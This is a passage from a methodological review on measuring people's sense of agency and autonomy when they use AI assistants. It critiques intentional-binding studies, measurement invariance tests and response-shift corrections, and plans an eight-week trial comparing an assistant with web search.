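The shift in the press is called action binding, and the shift in the beep is called outcome binding. Their sum is the total binding:

$$[2.71 - (-4.10)] + [16.46 - (-19.64)] = 6.81 + 36.10 = 42.91 \text{ ms}.$$

The 250 ms gap shrank by about 43 ms relative to the baselines. In the active blocks alone, participants placed the press 2.71 ms late and the beep 19.64 ms early, which shortens the gap by only 22.35 ms. Nearly half of the binding comes from errors in the baselines, where people reported an isolated press slightly early and an isolated beep late.

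When participants tapped their own arm instead of the button, total binding rose to 109 ms, and 15 of the 18 showed more binding with the arm. Bergström and colleagues repeated the comparison with 21 people and found 96 ms for the arm and 54 ms for the button. The averages are similar across the two studies, but individuals differ widely. Coyle and colleagues report a standard deviation of 67 ms around the button average of 43 ms. If the scores are normally distributed, about a quarter of people would show no binding or the reverse effect with the button.

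The clock method is also slow, and people have to watch the clock throughout each trial. Coyle and colleagues needed 320 trials and about 70 minutes per person to compare two input devices. In interval estimation, a quicker method, people judge the length of the gap between action and outcome, either by giving a number of milliseconds or by holding down a key for as long as they think the gap lasted. This method works with visual tasks, but it cannot separate action binding from outcome binding.

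Coyle and colleagues list as an advantage that interval estimation needs only one measurement per condition, but this convenience comes at a high price. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, point out that a raw error in estimating an interval is not binding, because people misjudge durations for many reasons. Binding is the difference between estimates after a voluntary action and estimates in a suitable baseline, such as a passive movement. To compare an assistant with web search, researchers would therefore need to compare two differences:

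$$\Delta = (P_A - V_A) - (P_S - V_S),$$

where $V$ is the average estimate after a voluntary action, $P$ is the average estimate in the passive baseline, and the subscripts stand for the assistant and search. Kong and colleagues show how easily researchers skip this step. Mariano and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that binding is stronger when a light comes on near a person than when it comes on farther away. Their own figures implied a difference in binding of about 11 ms on a computer screen and 1 ms on a real table, and they had not tested either difference directly.

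### What happens when a computer helps

The missing baseline also affects a well-known result on computer assistance. In their second experiment, Coyle and colleagues had 24 people move a mouse pointer to one of two targets and click it. A beep followed 150, 400 or 700 ms later, and participants estimated the delay. The assistance was an algorithm that pulled the pointer towards the nearer target. With no assistance, people underestimated the delay by 17 ms on average, and with mild assistance by 16 ms. With medium assistance they overestimated it by 10 ms, and with high assistance by 5 ms.

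Coyle and colleagues infer that a computer can help up to a certain point without weakening the user's sense of agency, and that help beyond that point reduces it. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild assistance, so simply knowing about the help did not change their estimates. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes similar results from Berberian and colleagues (2012), who studied automation in aviation.

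However, the evidence for a tipping point is weak. The overall difference between the four levels only just reached the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05). Among neighbouring levels, only mild and medium assistance differed significantly, by 26 ms. The highest level produced slightly less overestimation than the medium level.

There were no passive trials either. When a pointer drifts towards its target, the person using it has to move differently. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, cite ample evidence that moving, and even preparing to move, can alter the perception of time. The 26 ms could therefore reflect a change in how people moved their hands, even if they felt just as responsible for the beep.

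### Whether binding depends on intention

A passive baseline helps, but pressing a button differs from watching an event in several ways. The person who presses the button intends to do so, moves a finger, feels the key and knows roughly when the press will come. She also sees a plausible cause for what follows. Researchers disagree about which of these differences produces binding.

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, used virtual reality to separate intentional action from perceived causation. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it move by itself. Binding was just as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button themselves, but in a follow-up experiment they reported more agency when they pressed it. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that binding requires only that people perceive,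 through several senses, that one event caused another.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this. In each of three experiments with 26 people, participants judged the delay as shorter after a real press than after watching a virtual hand, by 64, 36 and 32 ms. They had suspected that people's tendency to guess near the middle of the range had hidden the difference in the original study. They tried to reduce that tendency by presenting each delay in its own block, but this had no clear effect. Wiesing and Zimmermann now suspect that the original study's hand tracking was imprecise.

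Their third experiment followed the original most closely, replaying each participant's own recorded hand movements. The data were still about four times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none (a Bayes factor of 4.1). They conclude that binding depends on intention, but the experiments do not quite show this, because participants who pressed the button also moved their arm, while those who watched kept still.

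Other experiments compare active with passive movement and find little sign that intention matters. Gutzeit and colleagues report that Kirsch, Kunde and Herbort (2019) found no difference in binding between voluntary and involuntary actions once people could predict when the involuntary ones would occur. In a 2024 study by Kong's team, participants either pressed a key or had the experimenter push their finger down on it, then judged the delay before a virtual bulb lit up. Bayes factors favoured no difference between these conditions, but in both, people judged the delay as shorter than when they only watched the unlit bulb appear and then light up.

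The findings of Wiesing and Zimmermann and of Kong and colleagues are compatible if a movement of one's own body produces much of the effect. Pressing a key should then differ from merely watching a press, as Wiesing and Zimmermann found, but not from having one's finger pushed down on the key, as Kong and colleagues found. This explanation would not account for Suzuki and colleagues' result.

Gutzeit and colleagues kept the movement the same and changed only what people believed about it. Their first experiment used a standard comparison, in which 40 people either pressed a key that changed a symbol's colour or watched a symbol appear and change colour by itself. They underestimated the delay before the colour change by 149 ms when they acted and 79 ms when they watched. This larger underestimate for actions is the usual binding effect.

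In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions, and the press always triggered a colour change. In one condition, the symbols had already been changing colour at random, so the final change seemed likely to have happened anyway. People's ratings showed that they felt responsible only in the other condition. But they underestimated the delay by nearly the same amount in both, by an average of 131 ms when they felt responsible and 143 ms when they did not. A Bayes factor of 7.4 favoured no difference, although the two conditions differed at the shortest delay.

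Someone who trusts binding could reply that the key press did cause the final change, and that participants may have had an unreflective feeling of causing it even though they judged otherwise. This is possible, but accepting it makes binding very hard to test. If every disagreement between binding and ratings is treated as a difference between feeling and judgement, no rating can be evidence against binding as a measure of the feeling. Its supporters then need other evidence that it measures agency at all. Kong and colleagues make the related point that binding is an implicit measure because people do not have to reflect on their agency, but that this does not make it a measure of an implicit sense of agency.

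### Testing the missing correlations

If binding and ratings reflect the same sense of agency, people who score high on one would probably score high on the other. Dewey and Knoblich tested this and added another implicit measure, sensory attenuation, in which people perceive the effects of their own actions as less intense. Participants heard two tones and judged which was louder. They triggered the first tone themselves in some blocks, and the computer triggered it in others. The computer adjusted the second tone until the two seemed equally loud, which showed how loud the first had seemed. In a separate task, participants held down a key to reproduce delays of 200, 400 and 1,200 ms.

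The group as a whole showed clear binding, but sensory attenuation appeared only among people who had done the binding task first. Across individuals, the correlations were 0.13 to 0.25 between binding and attenuation, 0.08 to 0.21 between binding and the ratings, and -0.02 and 0.17 between attenuation and the ratings. None was significant, and Dewey and Knoblich conclude that the measures seem to reflect different processes.

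Measurement error could produce much the same pattern. The previous section's correction of correlations for random error rests on the attenuation formula, which has nothing to do with sensory attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y},$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. The error in one measure is unrelated to the error in the other, so it adds to the variation in each without adding to what they share. Suppose binding and ratings truly correlate at 0.5, and their reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.8. The expected observed correlation is

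$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.28.$$

With 78 people, a study has about a 71% chance of finding such a correlation significant, and less after correcting for the number of correlations tested. Dewey and Knoblich chose their sample size to detect correlations of at least 0.3. But a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.17, and they would have about a 32% chance of detecting it.

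Dewey and Knoblich do not report reliabilities, but their other correlations help estimate them. Binding scores at different delays correlated at 0.41 to 0.72, so a reliability of 0.4 may be too low for binding. Ratings from the two tasks correlated at only 0.33, so a reliability of 0.8 may be too high for the ratings, although the tasks also differed in their delays. With reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.33, a true correlation of 0.5 would produce an observed correlation of 0.24.

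The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. A typical correlation between binding and ratings in this study was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about -0.10 to 0.34. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 widens that interval to between -0.17 and 0.61. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. They are much less consistent with the two measures capturing nearly the same thing, because a true correlation of 0.9 would have appeared as about 0.51, which is above the uncorrected interval.

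Dewey and Knoblich's advice not to use binding as a substitute for ratings is therefore better supported than their explanation. Even two measures with a true correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance. Participants also had little reason to doubt that their key presses caused the tones, and most gave fairly high ratings, which left less variation for any other measure to correlate with.

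Different ways of measuring binding do not seem to agree either. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study by Siebertz and Jansen in which binding measured with the clock was unrelated to binding measured with interval estimates. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* (Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that action binding and outcome binding are also uncorrelated. The same caution about noise applies, especially because each score is a difference between two averages and contains the errors of both. But researchers who report "binding" should at least say which kind they measured, because a result from one method may not hold for another.

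Correlations across people also don't show whether the measures change together when the conditions change, which is what matters most in a trial. In the second experiment by Gutzeit and colleagues, the measures did not change together.

### Giving instructions to a computer

Didion and colleagues studied a situation closer to using an assistant, in which a person gives an instruction and a computer acts on it. They ran two experiments online, and in the first they analysed data from 35 of the 36 participants. Each participant pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said a direction, and a square moved that way. In the specific condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. After each trial, participants estimated how much time had passed between key press and beep, beep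 and voice, or voice and movement.

People underestimated the gap between press and beep, estimated the gap between beep and voice about correctly, and overestimated the gap between voice and movement. Whether an estimate counts as too short or too long depends on a statistical adjustment, discussed below. Choosing the direction made no difference to the estimates. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the beep but not over the final movement.

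The second experiment used a more meaningful task, and the analysis included 47 of the 50 participants. People directed a ghost to the left or right to win or lose points, and the voice answered the key press directly, without a beep. Adjusted estimates were 42 ms too short for the gap between press and voice (p = 0.006) and 31 ms too long for the gap between voice and movement (p = 0.059). Again, choosing the direction did not change the estimates.

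Participants in this experiment also rated how far they had caused the ghost to move. Whether they won or lost points, they mostly felt that they had caused it when they chose the direction, and mostly felt that they had not when the computer chose. Good luck alone was therefore not enough to make people feel in control, which is evidence against the idea that ratings simply follow success. Most people seem to have interpreted the question as being about the direction, which was the part that mattered to them. Pressing the space bar made the ghost move in both conditions, so a strictly literal participant would have claimed to cause the movement in both.

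The ratings support Didion and colleagues' claim that people feel responsible for an outcome when they choose it. Their claim about the unreflective feeling of agency is much less secure, because neither experiment had a passive baseline. Longer gaps produced more negative errors, so the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of gap length. They then tested whether the remaining errors (residuals) differed from zero, and interpreted a negative average as binding.

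Zero is not a neutral point in such an analysis. In an ordinary regression that includes all the trials, the residuals average zero by construction. Suppose $d_k$ is the average error peculiar to one kind of gap, after allowing for length. With equal numbers of trials and similar lengths, the average residual for that kind of gap is roughly

$$d_k - \bar{d},$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average of $d_k$ over all kinds of gap. The test therefore compares each gap with the average gap. It does not compare it with what people would have perceived if they had not acted.

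Suppose a passive baseline would have shown 60 ms of binding between press and voice and 20 ms between voice and movement. The average is 40 ms, so the residuals would be about -20 ms and +20 ms. A researcher would report binding for the voice and none for the movement, although both perceived gaps shrank. The same residuals would appear if there were no binding anywhere and people judged a gap ending with speech as shorter than one beginning with it. This is quite possible, because a spoken word lasts longer than a beep and people must decide which moment of the word to use when judging the gap.

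Didion and colleagues report that the unadjusted errors gave similar patterns in the first experiment. This makes it less likely that the regression produced the patterns, but the unadjusted errors also lack a baseline. The experiments show that people judge the gaps differently. To show which gaps involve binding, the researchers would need passive trials, in which the same voice and movement occur without a key press and with equally clear warning of when they will begin. They could then subtract the active estimates from the passive ones for each kind of gap.

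### From under a second to eight weeks

Even a perfect measure of binding would have a narrow use. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) recommend binding for many interactions with technology because it works at the timescale of bodily movement, usually less than a second, but they warn that it may not suit tasks that unfold over much longer periods. Some experiments have found binding with delays of up to four seconds, but that is still far shorter than the weeks a person may spend deciding whether to change jobs.

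In a conversation with an AI assistant, it is also unclear which action and outcome to time. A user types for a minute and presses Enter, and the reply appears word by word. Researchers could measure the gap between the key press and the first word, but the result would depend on how quickly the system responds. It would also reflect the experience of making text appear, which has little to do with who decided what to do about the job.

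Suppose the woman who sent a message asking her partner to wait heard a sound from her phone when she pressed "send". She might perceive the press and the sound as closer together than they were. There is no reason to expect the amount of binding to depend on whether she had wanted to wait all along or the assistant had talked her into it, because the movement, the delay and the sound would be the same in both cases. Limerick and colleagues also describe work by Kumar and Srinivasan in which control over the details of a movement did not affect people's sense of agency once they controlled the goal. If that holds for assistants, the choice of goals matters more than anything we could measure from a key press.

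Binding is better suited to questions about an interface, such as whether confirming a payment by voice feels different from pressing a key. For these questions too, researchers need a matched baseline for each version, and they should describe the result as a difference in time perception unless other evidence connects it to agency. Adding the clock method to the example trial would take about 35 minutes per person, or more than 230 hours for 400 participants, and would not measure their agency over their decisions.

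Ratings of particular decisions are a better choice for the trial if the questions separate the parts of a decision. After a participant settles on a plan, researchers could ask her to rate separately how far she chose the option, supplied the reasons for it and determined the details. The woman with the message might rate herself high on the choice and low on the wording, and an average would hide this. Participants in the search group can answer the same questions, since they too may have taken an option or a reason from something they read.

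A single rating is likely to be noisy. Ratings correlated at only 0.33 across Dewey and Knoblich's two tasks. If ratings of different decisions correlate that weakly, the average of six would have a reliability of about 0.75. Collecting six ratings over eight weeks would take each participant only a few minutes, but repeatedly asking people who made a decision may lead some of them to do more of the deciding themselves next time.

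## Checking that scores mean the same across groups, products and time

Eight weeks with an assistant may change how people read a question, so the average scores of the two groups in the example trial could differ even if their autonomy did not. Measurement invariance is the condition that people with the same level of a quality have the same expected score, whatever their group, product or time of testing. Researchers can test part of this condition from the answers alone but must assume the rest.

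### The measurement model

The simple model of a questionnaire answer in the first section left out the intercept, which matters as soon as there are two groups. For person $i$ in group $g$ answering item $j$,

$$x_{ijg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ijg}.$$

The intercept $\tau_{jg}$ is the expected answer of someone whose latent level is zero, a point that researchers usually place at the average of one group. Researchers call $\lambda_{jg}$ the loading, and the other terms are as before. If the loadings are the same in both groups, the groups' average answers to an item differ by

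$$\Delta \bar{x}_j = \Delta\tau_j + \lambda_j\,\Delta\bar{\eta}.$$

Only the second term is a difference in autonomy, but the raw scores contain the sum of the two.

Suppose an autonomy scale has four items, and two of them have intercepts 0.3 points higher among AI users, perhaps because those two mention having options. The average of the four items rises by $2 \times 0.3 / 4 = 0.15$ points with no change in autonomy. If the loadings are 0.8 and latent autonomy and each item have a standard deviation of 1, a trial with 200 people per group has about a 42% chance of finding a significant difference, when the chance should be 5%. A larger trial is more likely to produce this false result, and with 1,000 people per group it is almost certain.

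### Four levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish four levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which latent variable | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly autonomy relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of autonomy |
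| Strict | The error variances as well | The spread and correlations of raw scores |

A Spanish need-satisfaction scale shows how the first requirement can fail. *Time perspectives and procrastination in university students* reports that two of the scale's five autonomy items grouped with the competence items. Those two were about feeling free in general, while the other three were about having a say in course content, which most of the students did not have. If the items split this way in only one group of a trial, the two groups' "autonomy" scores would measure different things.

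*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, points out that metric invariance is enough for comparing regression coefficients. A shift in an intercept adds the same amount to everyone's answer within a group, so it changes the group's average but does not affect whether people with more autonomy are also happier. The example trial's main question is about averages, so it needs scalar invariance. It does not need strict invariance, because random errors average out to zero in both groups even if one group answers more erratically.

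### How the tests work and how they mislead

To test invariance, researchers fit the same factor model to all groups at once. They first let every loading and intercept differ between groups, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and finally the error variances. When they make the intercepts equal, they let the groups' latent averages differ, so that a real difference in autonomy can appear in those averages.

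Each restriction usually makes the model fit a little worse. A chi-square test shows whether the fit worsens by more than chance would explain, but in large samples it also detects differences too small to matter. Most researchers therefore look at changes in fit indices. They accept a restriction if the comparative fit index (CFI) falls by no more than 0.01 and the root-mean-square error of approximation, a measure of misfit, rises by no more than 0.015.

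Olafsen, Halvari and Frølund (2021), in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale*, applied these rules to a work version of the BPNSFS. They compared 281 Norwegian employees in finance and sales, 299 dental hygienists and 459 municipal employees. The CFI was 0.943 for the configural model, 0.937 for the metric model and 0.928 for the scalar model. The restrictions added in the metric and scalar models both failed the chi-square test, but Olafsen and colleagues accepted them because the CFI fell by less than 0.01 at each step.

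However, the two falls add up to 0.015. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of AI-generated advice on saving water and energy, compares the scalar model directly with the configural one. The Norwegian groups would have failed under that rule.

The result also depends on how many items researchers test together. The CFI measures misfit relative to a model in which all the items are uncorrelated, and that model fits worse with every extra set of correlated items. In the example with two shifted items out of four, the CFI would fall by about 0.03 if researchers tested only the autonomy items, which is a clear failure. If they instead tested all 24 items of a scale like the BPNSFS, and the other 20 had similar loadings and no shift, the CFI would fall by at most about 0.005. The scale would then pass, even though its autonomy score would be just as biased. Researchers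 who care about autonomy should therefore also test the autonomy items separately.

A scale can pass a test for equal loadings across groups even when some of its items work backwards. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* compares 700 people who knew little about AI with 176 who knew more. Forcing the loadings to be equal lowered the CFI by 0.009, just within the limit. But when the researchers read the loadings, they found that some were negative in the group that knew little about AI, so people in that group with more of the latent quality agreed less with those items.

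The choice of factors can also decide whether a scale passes an invariance test. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI by 0.015 when all the questions about military AI formed one factor, and by 0.009 when lethal and non-lethal uses formed two, so the same answers failed with one factor and passed with two. Researchers still disagree about whether the BPNSFS has three factors or six, so they could easily reach opposite conclusions about its invariance.

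Studies are more useful if they report the estimated difference in each intercept, in points on the answer scale, with a confidence interval. Readers can then work out how much bias the difference would cause, as in the 0.15-point example.

### When every item shifts

Now suppose that all four intercepts are 0.3 higher among AI users and autonomy is still unchanged. The scalar model assumes that the intercepts are equal, so it can explain the higher answers only by a higher latent average:

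$$0.3 = 0.8 \times \Delta\bar{\eta}, \qquad \Delta\bar{\eta} = \frac{0.3}{0.8} = 0.375.$$

The model fits perfectly, the scale passes the invariance test, and the trial appears to show a gain of more than a third of a standard deviation. With 200 people per group, the difference in raw scores would be statistically significant about 94% of the time. A larger sample would not reveal the error, because a uniform shift and a real gain produce the same pattern of answers. If the loadings differ between items, a shift is undetectable when it is proportional to each item's loading.

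An invariance test can only find items that shift differently from the others. This is a serious limitation in research on AI products, because several likely biases, such as a general liking for the product, shift all the items together. Reversed items reduce the bias from a habit of agreeing, as the section on questionnaires explained, but they don't reduce the bias from liking the product. A person who likes a product will agree more that she felt free and less that she felt pressured, just as a person with more autonomy would.

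### Evidence for need-satisfaction scales

Zayed, Omara and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version of the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction-Frustration Scale*, tested the BPNSFS with 1,082 students in Oman, Saudi Arabia, Palestine, Qatar and Jordan. Scalar invariance held between men and women, as the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by only 0.004 in total. Their figures do not support their conclusion that it also held across the five countries. Requiring equal loadings across countries lowered the CFI from 0.917 to 0.895, more than twice the largest fall they had said they would accept. They relied on the other fit index, and list this among the study's limitations.

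The correlations suggest that students in the five countries did not answer the same way. In Jordan, the three satisfaction scores correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.73, and the three frustration scores at 0.64 to 0.68. Autonomy satisfaction and autonomy frustration were almost unrelated (0.09). In Saudi Arabia, the satisfaction scores correlated at only 0.24 to 0.39, and autonomy satisfaction had the expected negative correlation with autonomy frustration (-0.21). We would expect the pattern in Jordan if some students there tended to agree with every statement.

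This matters because Zayed and colleagues compare the countries' averages. They report that autonomy satisfaction was higher in Jordan than in the other four countries, but their table gives Jordan an average of 3.68, below Palestine (3.71) and Qatar (3.74). Their claim that such differences "reflect changes in true scores rather than measurement artifacts" would be too strong even if the scale had passed, because a shift in every item would go unnoticed.

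The work version did somewhat better across languages. Olafsen and colleagues combined their Norwegian groups and compared them with 393 American workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Forcing all the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI by 0.011, just over the limit. Letting the intercept of one relatedness item differ reduced the drop to 0.007. This result is partial scalar invariance, in which most intercepts are equal and the rest can differ.

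None of the exceptions was an autonomy item, which is encouraging. But the researchers tested all 24 items together, so they could have missed a moderate shift in the autonomy items. The language groups also differed in nationality, occupation and method of recruitment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

*Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* compares the autonomy and competence items across the banking chatbot, the powered glove and the voice assistant. It reports metric but not scalar invariance, both across these technologies and between the German and English versions. This supports comparing how strongly autonomy predicts people's wish to use each technology, but not ranking the technologies by average autonomy, which is probably what a company choosing between two designs would want to do. The language comparison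 is also confounded, because the German speakers rated the chatbot and the English speakers rated a rehabilitation robot.

### AI users, AI products and months of use

No published study appears to have tested whether an established autonomy scale has scalar invariance between AI users and non-users, between competing AI assistants, or before and after months of use. The example trial would need the test between users and non-users and the test before and after months of use.

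The closest study of users and non-users gives some reason to doubt that scores mean the same for both. In *Validating the AIM–N*, Maska, Vlachopanou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 904 students, mostly in Greece, about AI and their motivation to study. They compared five groups, ranging from students who never used AI for academic work to those who used it very often. Forcing the item intercepts to be equal across groups lowered the comparative fit index (CFI) by 0.018. To get an acceptable fit, they let two intercepts differ for students who never used AI. One belonged to an item meant to measure autonomy, "I feel more in control of my learning when I use AI tools", which students who never use AI can only answer by guessing.

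The details are unclear because, according to another part of the paper, the tested model did not include this item. Only 6% of the students, or about 54, never used AI. In such a test, a group's influence on the overall misfit depends on its size. If the other students all answered alike, a shift among these 54 would produce less than a quarter of the misfit it would in a sample split evenly between users and non-users. The test was therefore poorly suited to finding differences in the group that mattered most.

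Studies of other qualities have not filled the gap. *Measuring Positive and Negative Attitudes Associated With the Use of Artificial Intelligence* finds scalar invariance between nurses who were and were not aware of AI in healthcare, but being aware of AI is different from using it, and the scale measures attitudes rather than autonomy. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) finds scalar invariance for a scale of reliance on AI across gender, field of study and whether students were the first in their family to attend university. Many researchers skip the test. *How generative AI enhances self-regulated learning in EFL learners* compares daily, weekly and monthly AI users without testing for invariance, and rightly calls the comparison indicative.

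The best evidence on repeated use comes from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults talked to an AI model once a week for four weeks. Before each conversation, they completed scales measuring trust in language models and enjoyment of thinking (need for cognition). Carrillo and colleagues conclude that both scales kept their meaning. However, the comparative fit index (CFI) for need for cognition fell by 0.011, which the researchers accepted by setting the limit at 0.011. The trust model fitted poorly even before they added any restrictions (a CFI of 0.891). Also, most of the 2,644 people who registered were not among the 770, and those who dropped out may have changed more.

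Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four AI models and published the data, which other researchers could use to test whether the trust scale works the same way for different AI products. However, four conversations involve much less use than eight weeks of planning one's life with an assistant, and neither scale measures autonomy.

### When "my own decision" comes to mean something else

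Health researchers have studied response shift, a change in the meaning of a person's answers, for decades because patients often adapt to illness and then judge their lives differently. Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, describe three forms: recalibration, a change in a person's internal standards; reprioritisation, a change in how important each part of a quality is to the person; and reconceptualisation, a change in what the quality means to the person.

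All three could happen to a man who spends several months using an assistant to plan his career. Each time he considers a job, the assistant questions him closely about what he wants. Before, he would have said a decision reflected what he really wanted if it was roughly right. Now he expects a much closer match and gives a 3 to a decision he would once have given a 4. He has recalibrated his standard, so his score falls even though his decisions suit him as well as before.

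His priorities may change too. He used to judge whether a decision was his own mainly by whether he had worked out the reasons, and less by whether he had the final say. Now that the assistant supplies most of the reasons, he gives more weight to the final say. This reprioritisation changes the loadings in the measurement model, whereas recalibration mainly changes the intercepts.

Finally, "my own decision" may take on a new meaning. At first he meant a decision he had reached without help, and now he means one he has examined and agreed with. Such a reconceptualisation can change which items belong together, and his score may rise sharply. It would be wrong to count the rise as a gain in autonomy, because his first and last answers are about different things. But response shift does not always make answers less valid. His old reading was about independence, and his new one is closer to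 the definition of autonomy in self-determination theory.

*Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* points out that psychological treatments often aim to change patients' frames of reference. An assistant that helps people clarify their values might do the same. If it does, researchers should report that change as a separate result.

In health research, response shift is fairly common but hard to measure consistently. Sawatzky and colleagues analysed 5,597 tests for it from 171 studies and estimated that a test had a 20% chance of detecting one. The chance was 29% for recalibration and 14% for the other two forms combined. It also rose from 16% when measurements were less than a month apart to 27% when they were more than a year apart, though the uncertainty around these figures is large. Detection depended more on the method, with rates of 14% for latent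 variable models and 50% for regression methods.

The average size of the shifts was 0.30 standard deviations, which would be large enough to create or hide a typical effect of an AI assistant. But Sawatzky and colleagues ignored the direction of each shift when averaging. Random error alone would make such an average greater than zero, so 0.30 probably overestimates the typical bias.

Response shift does not always change a study's conclusion. In *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found 89 studies with enough information to check this. In 61 of them, taking response shift into account changed the statistical significance or size of at least one result, or a decision based on it. But only 41% of the individual results changed in any of these ways, and decisions changed in 2%. In one study of adolescents, an apparent decline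 in mood became an improvement. In *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue*, one item ("Physically, I feel exhausted") shifted by 0.93 standard deviations, yet the estimated fall in fatigue was the same with and without the correction.

### Allowing some items to differ

Researchers have three main ways to correct for differences in what scores mean, and each replaces one assumption with another. Partial invariance takes the fewest resources because it needs no extra data. Researchers let the intercepts of the shifted items differ between groups and use the remaining items to compare the groups.

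This works only if researchers know which items have shifted. In the example, AI users score 0.3 higher than the search group on items A and B and the same on items C and D. The intercepts of A and B may have risen by 0.3 with no change in autonomy, or autonomy may have risen by 0.375 while the intercepts of C and D fell by 0.3. Both explanations fit the answers equally well, so researchers cannot tell from the data which is correct. If three of the four items had shifted, software that looks for the item that differs from the rest would wrongly flag the only one that had not shifted.

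Researchers should therefore name their reference items (anchors) before the trial starts. Good anchors are items whose answers the product is unlikely to change except by changing autonomy. An item about pressure from oneself or others might work, but an item about the number of options would not. If the anchors have shifted too, the result will still be wrong, so repeating the analysis with different anchors is worthwhile.

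A shift in how people answer an item may also be a finding. In a randomised trial, the two groups should answer alike at the start, apart from chance, so a difference in intercepts that emerges by the end is an effect of the assistant. If people say they have more options because they now do, the researchers should report that separately instead of adjusting the scores to remove it.

### Asking people to rate their earlier selves

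In a retrospective pre-test, or then-test, participants rate at the end of a study how they were at the beginning. The hope is that they will apply their new standard to both periods. Let $s_1$ be the effect of a person's standard at the end and $m$ the error in her memory of how autonomous she was. Ignoring other errors, the difference between her two final ratings is

$$(\eta_1 + s_1) - (\eta_0 + s_1 + m) = \eta_1 - \eta_0 - m.$$

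A change in a participant's standard cancels out even if it affects every item, which is an advantage over an invariance test. But the memory error remains. Suppose a participant's autonomy has not changed, but her stricter standard has lowered her rating from 3.8 to 3.4. If she remembers the start correctly, she will now rate it at 3.4 too, and the comparison will correctly show no change. If she believes the assistant has helped her and remembers being less free at the start than she was, she might rate it at 3.0, and the correction would show a gain of 0.4 that never happened.

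People who have put effort into a programme have a reason to remember themselves as worse off before it. Bartos, Posadas and colleagues (2023), in *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention*, found larger effects among 31 student musicians after adjusting with a then-test. Larger effects would appear whether the adjustment removed a bias or added one.

Some studies ask users how much AI has changed them, so users must remember the past and compare it with the present in a single answer. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), students reported moderate improvements in autonomy from using AI chatbots. The paper properly describes these as perceived benefits rather than evidence of causal change.

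Random assignment makes the then-test more informative because both groups in the example trial should have started with about the same average autonomy. If the assistant group's retrospective ratings are clearly lower than the search group's, the groups must differ in their standards or their memories. That would be a good reason to distrust a simple comparison of their final scores, even though the then-test cannot show whether standards or memories have changed.

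### Using stories to find people's standards

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of other people, which all participants rate on the same scale they use for themselves. One might describe Sam, who takes a job because his father threatens to cut him off, and another might describe Ana, who compares two jobs and picks the one she prefers. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings should reflect differences in standards. If AI users rate their own decisions 0.3 points higher than the search group does, but also rate Sam's and Ana's decisions 0.3 points higher, the apparent gain in autonomy disappears.

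Vignettes, like then-tests, can reveal a shift that affects every item, but only if two assumptions hold. Participants must judge others by the same standard as themselves, and they must all see the same level of autonomy in the person described. The first assumption can fail if participants excuse pressure in their own lives that they would criticise in someone else's. Liking the assistant in general might also raise participants' ratings of their own decisions without changing their ratings of Sam, and the vignettes would then miss the bias.

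The second assumption is hard to satisfy when a vignette involves AI. Suppose Leo accepts an assistant's recommendation after reading its reasons. Regular users may rate this as Leo's own decision, while others may not. The two groups could agree on what a 4 means but disagree about what makes a decision one's own. Subtracting their ratings of Leo would treat this disagreement as a difference in how they use the scale.

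It is better to include both kinds of vignette and compare how the two groups rate each one. If the assistant group rates Sam, Ana and Leo all higher than the search group does, it is probably using a more generous standard. If it rates only Leo higher, its idea of an autonomous decision has probably changed. Verdam and colleagues caution that using vignettes to adjust scores for response shift is not straightforward, so these comparisons are more useful for interpreting a result than for correcting it.

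Correction also adds noise. If vignette ratings vary as much as people's ratings of themselves and correlate with them at 0.3, subtracting one from the other increases the standard deviation by about 18%. A trial with a 94% chance of detecting a real difference would then have about an 84% chance. Participants in the example trial could rate three vignettes at the start and again at the end. Each time, they would rate their own decisions first so that the vignettes do not influence those ratings.

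## Keeping the measurement from changing the answer

Over eight weeks, participants in the example trial might complete two long questionnaires, rate six decisions and let researchers read their chats. This could make them more autonomous, or only make them say that they are. Both are forms of reactivity, which means that measuring changes the outcome or people's answers about it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but measuring can still affect one group more than the other.

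### How measuring changes people and their answers

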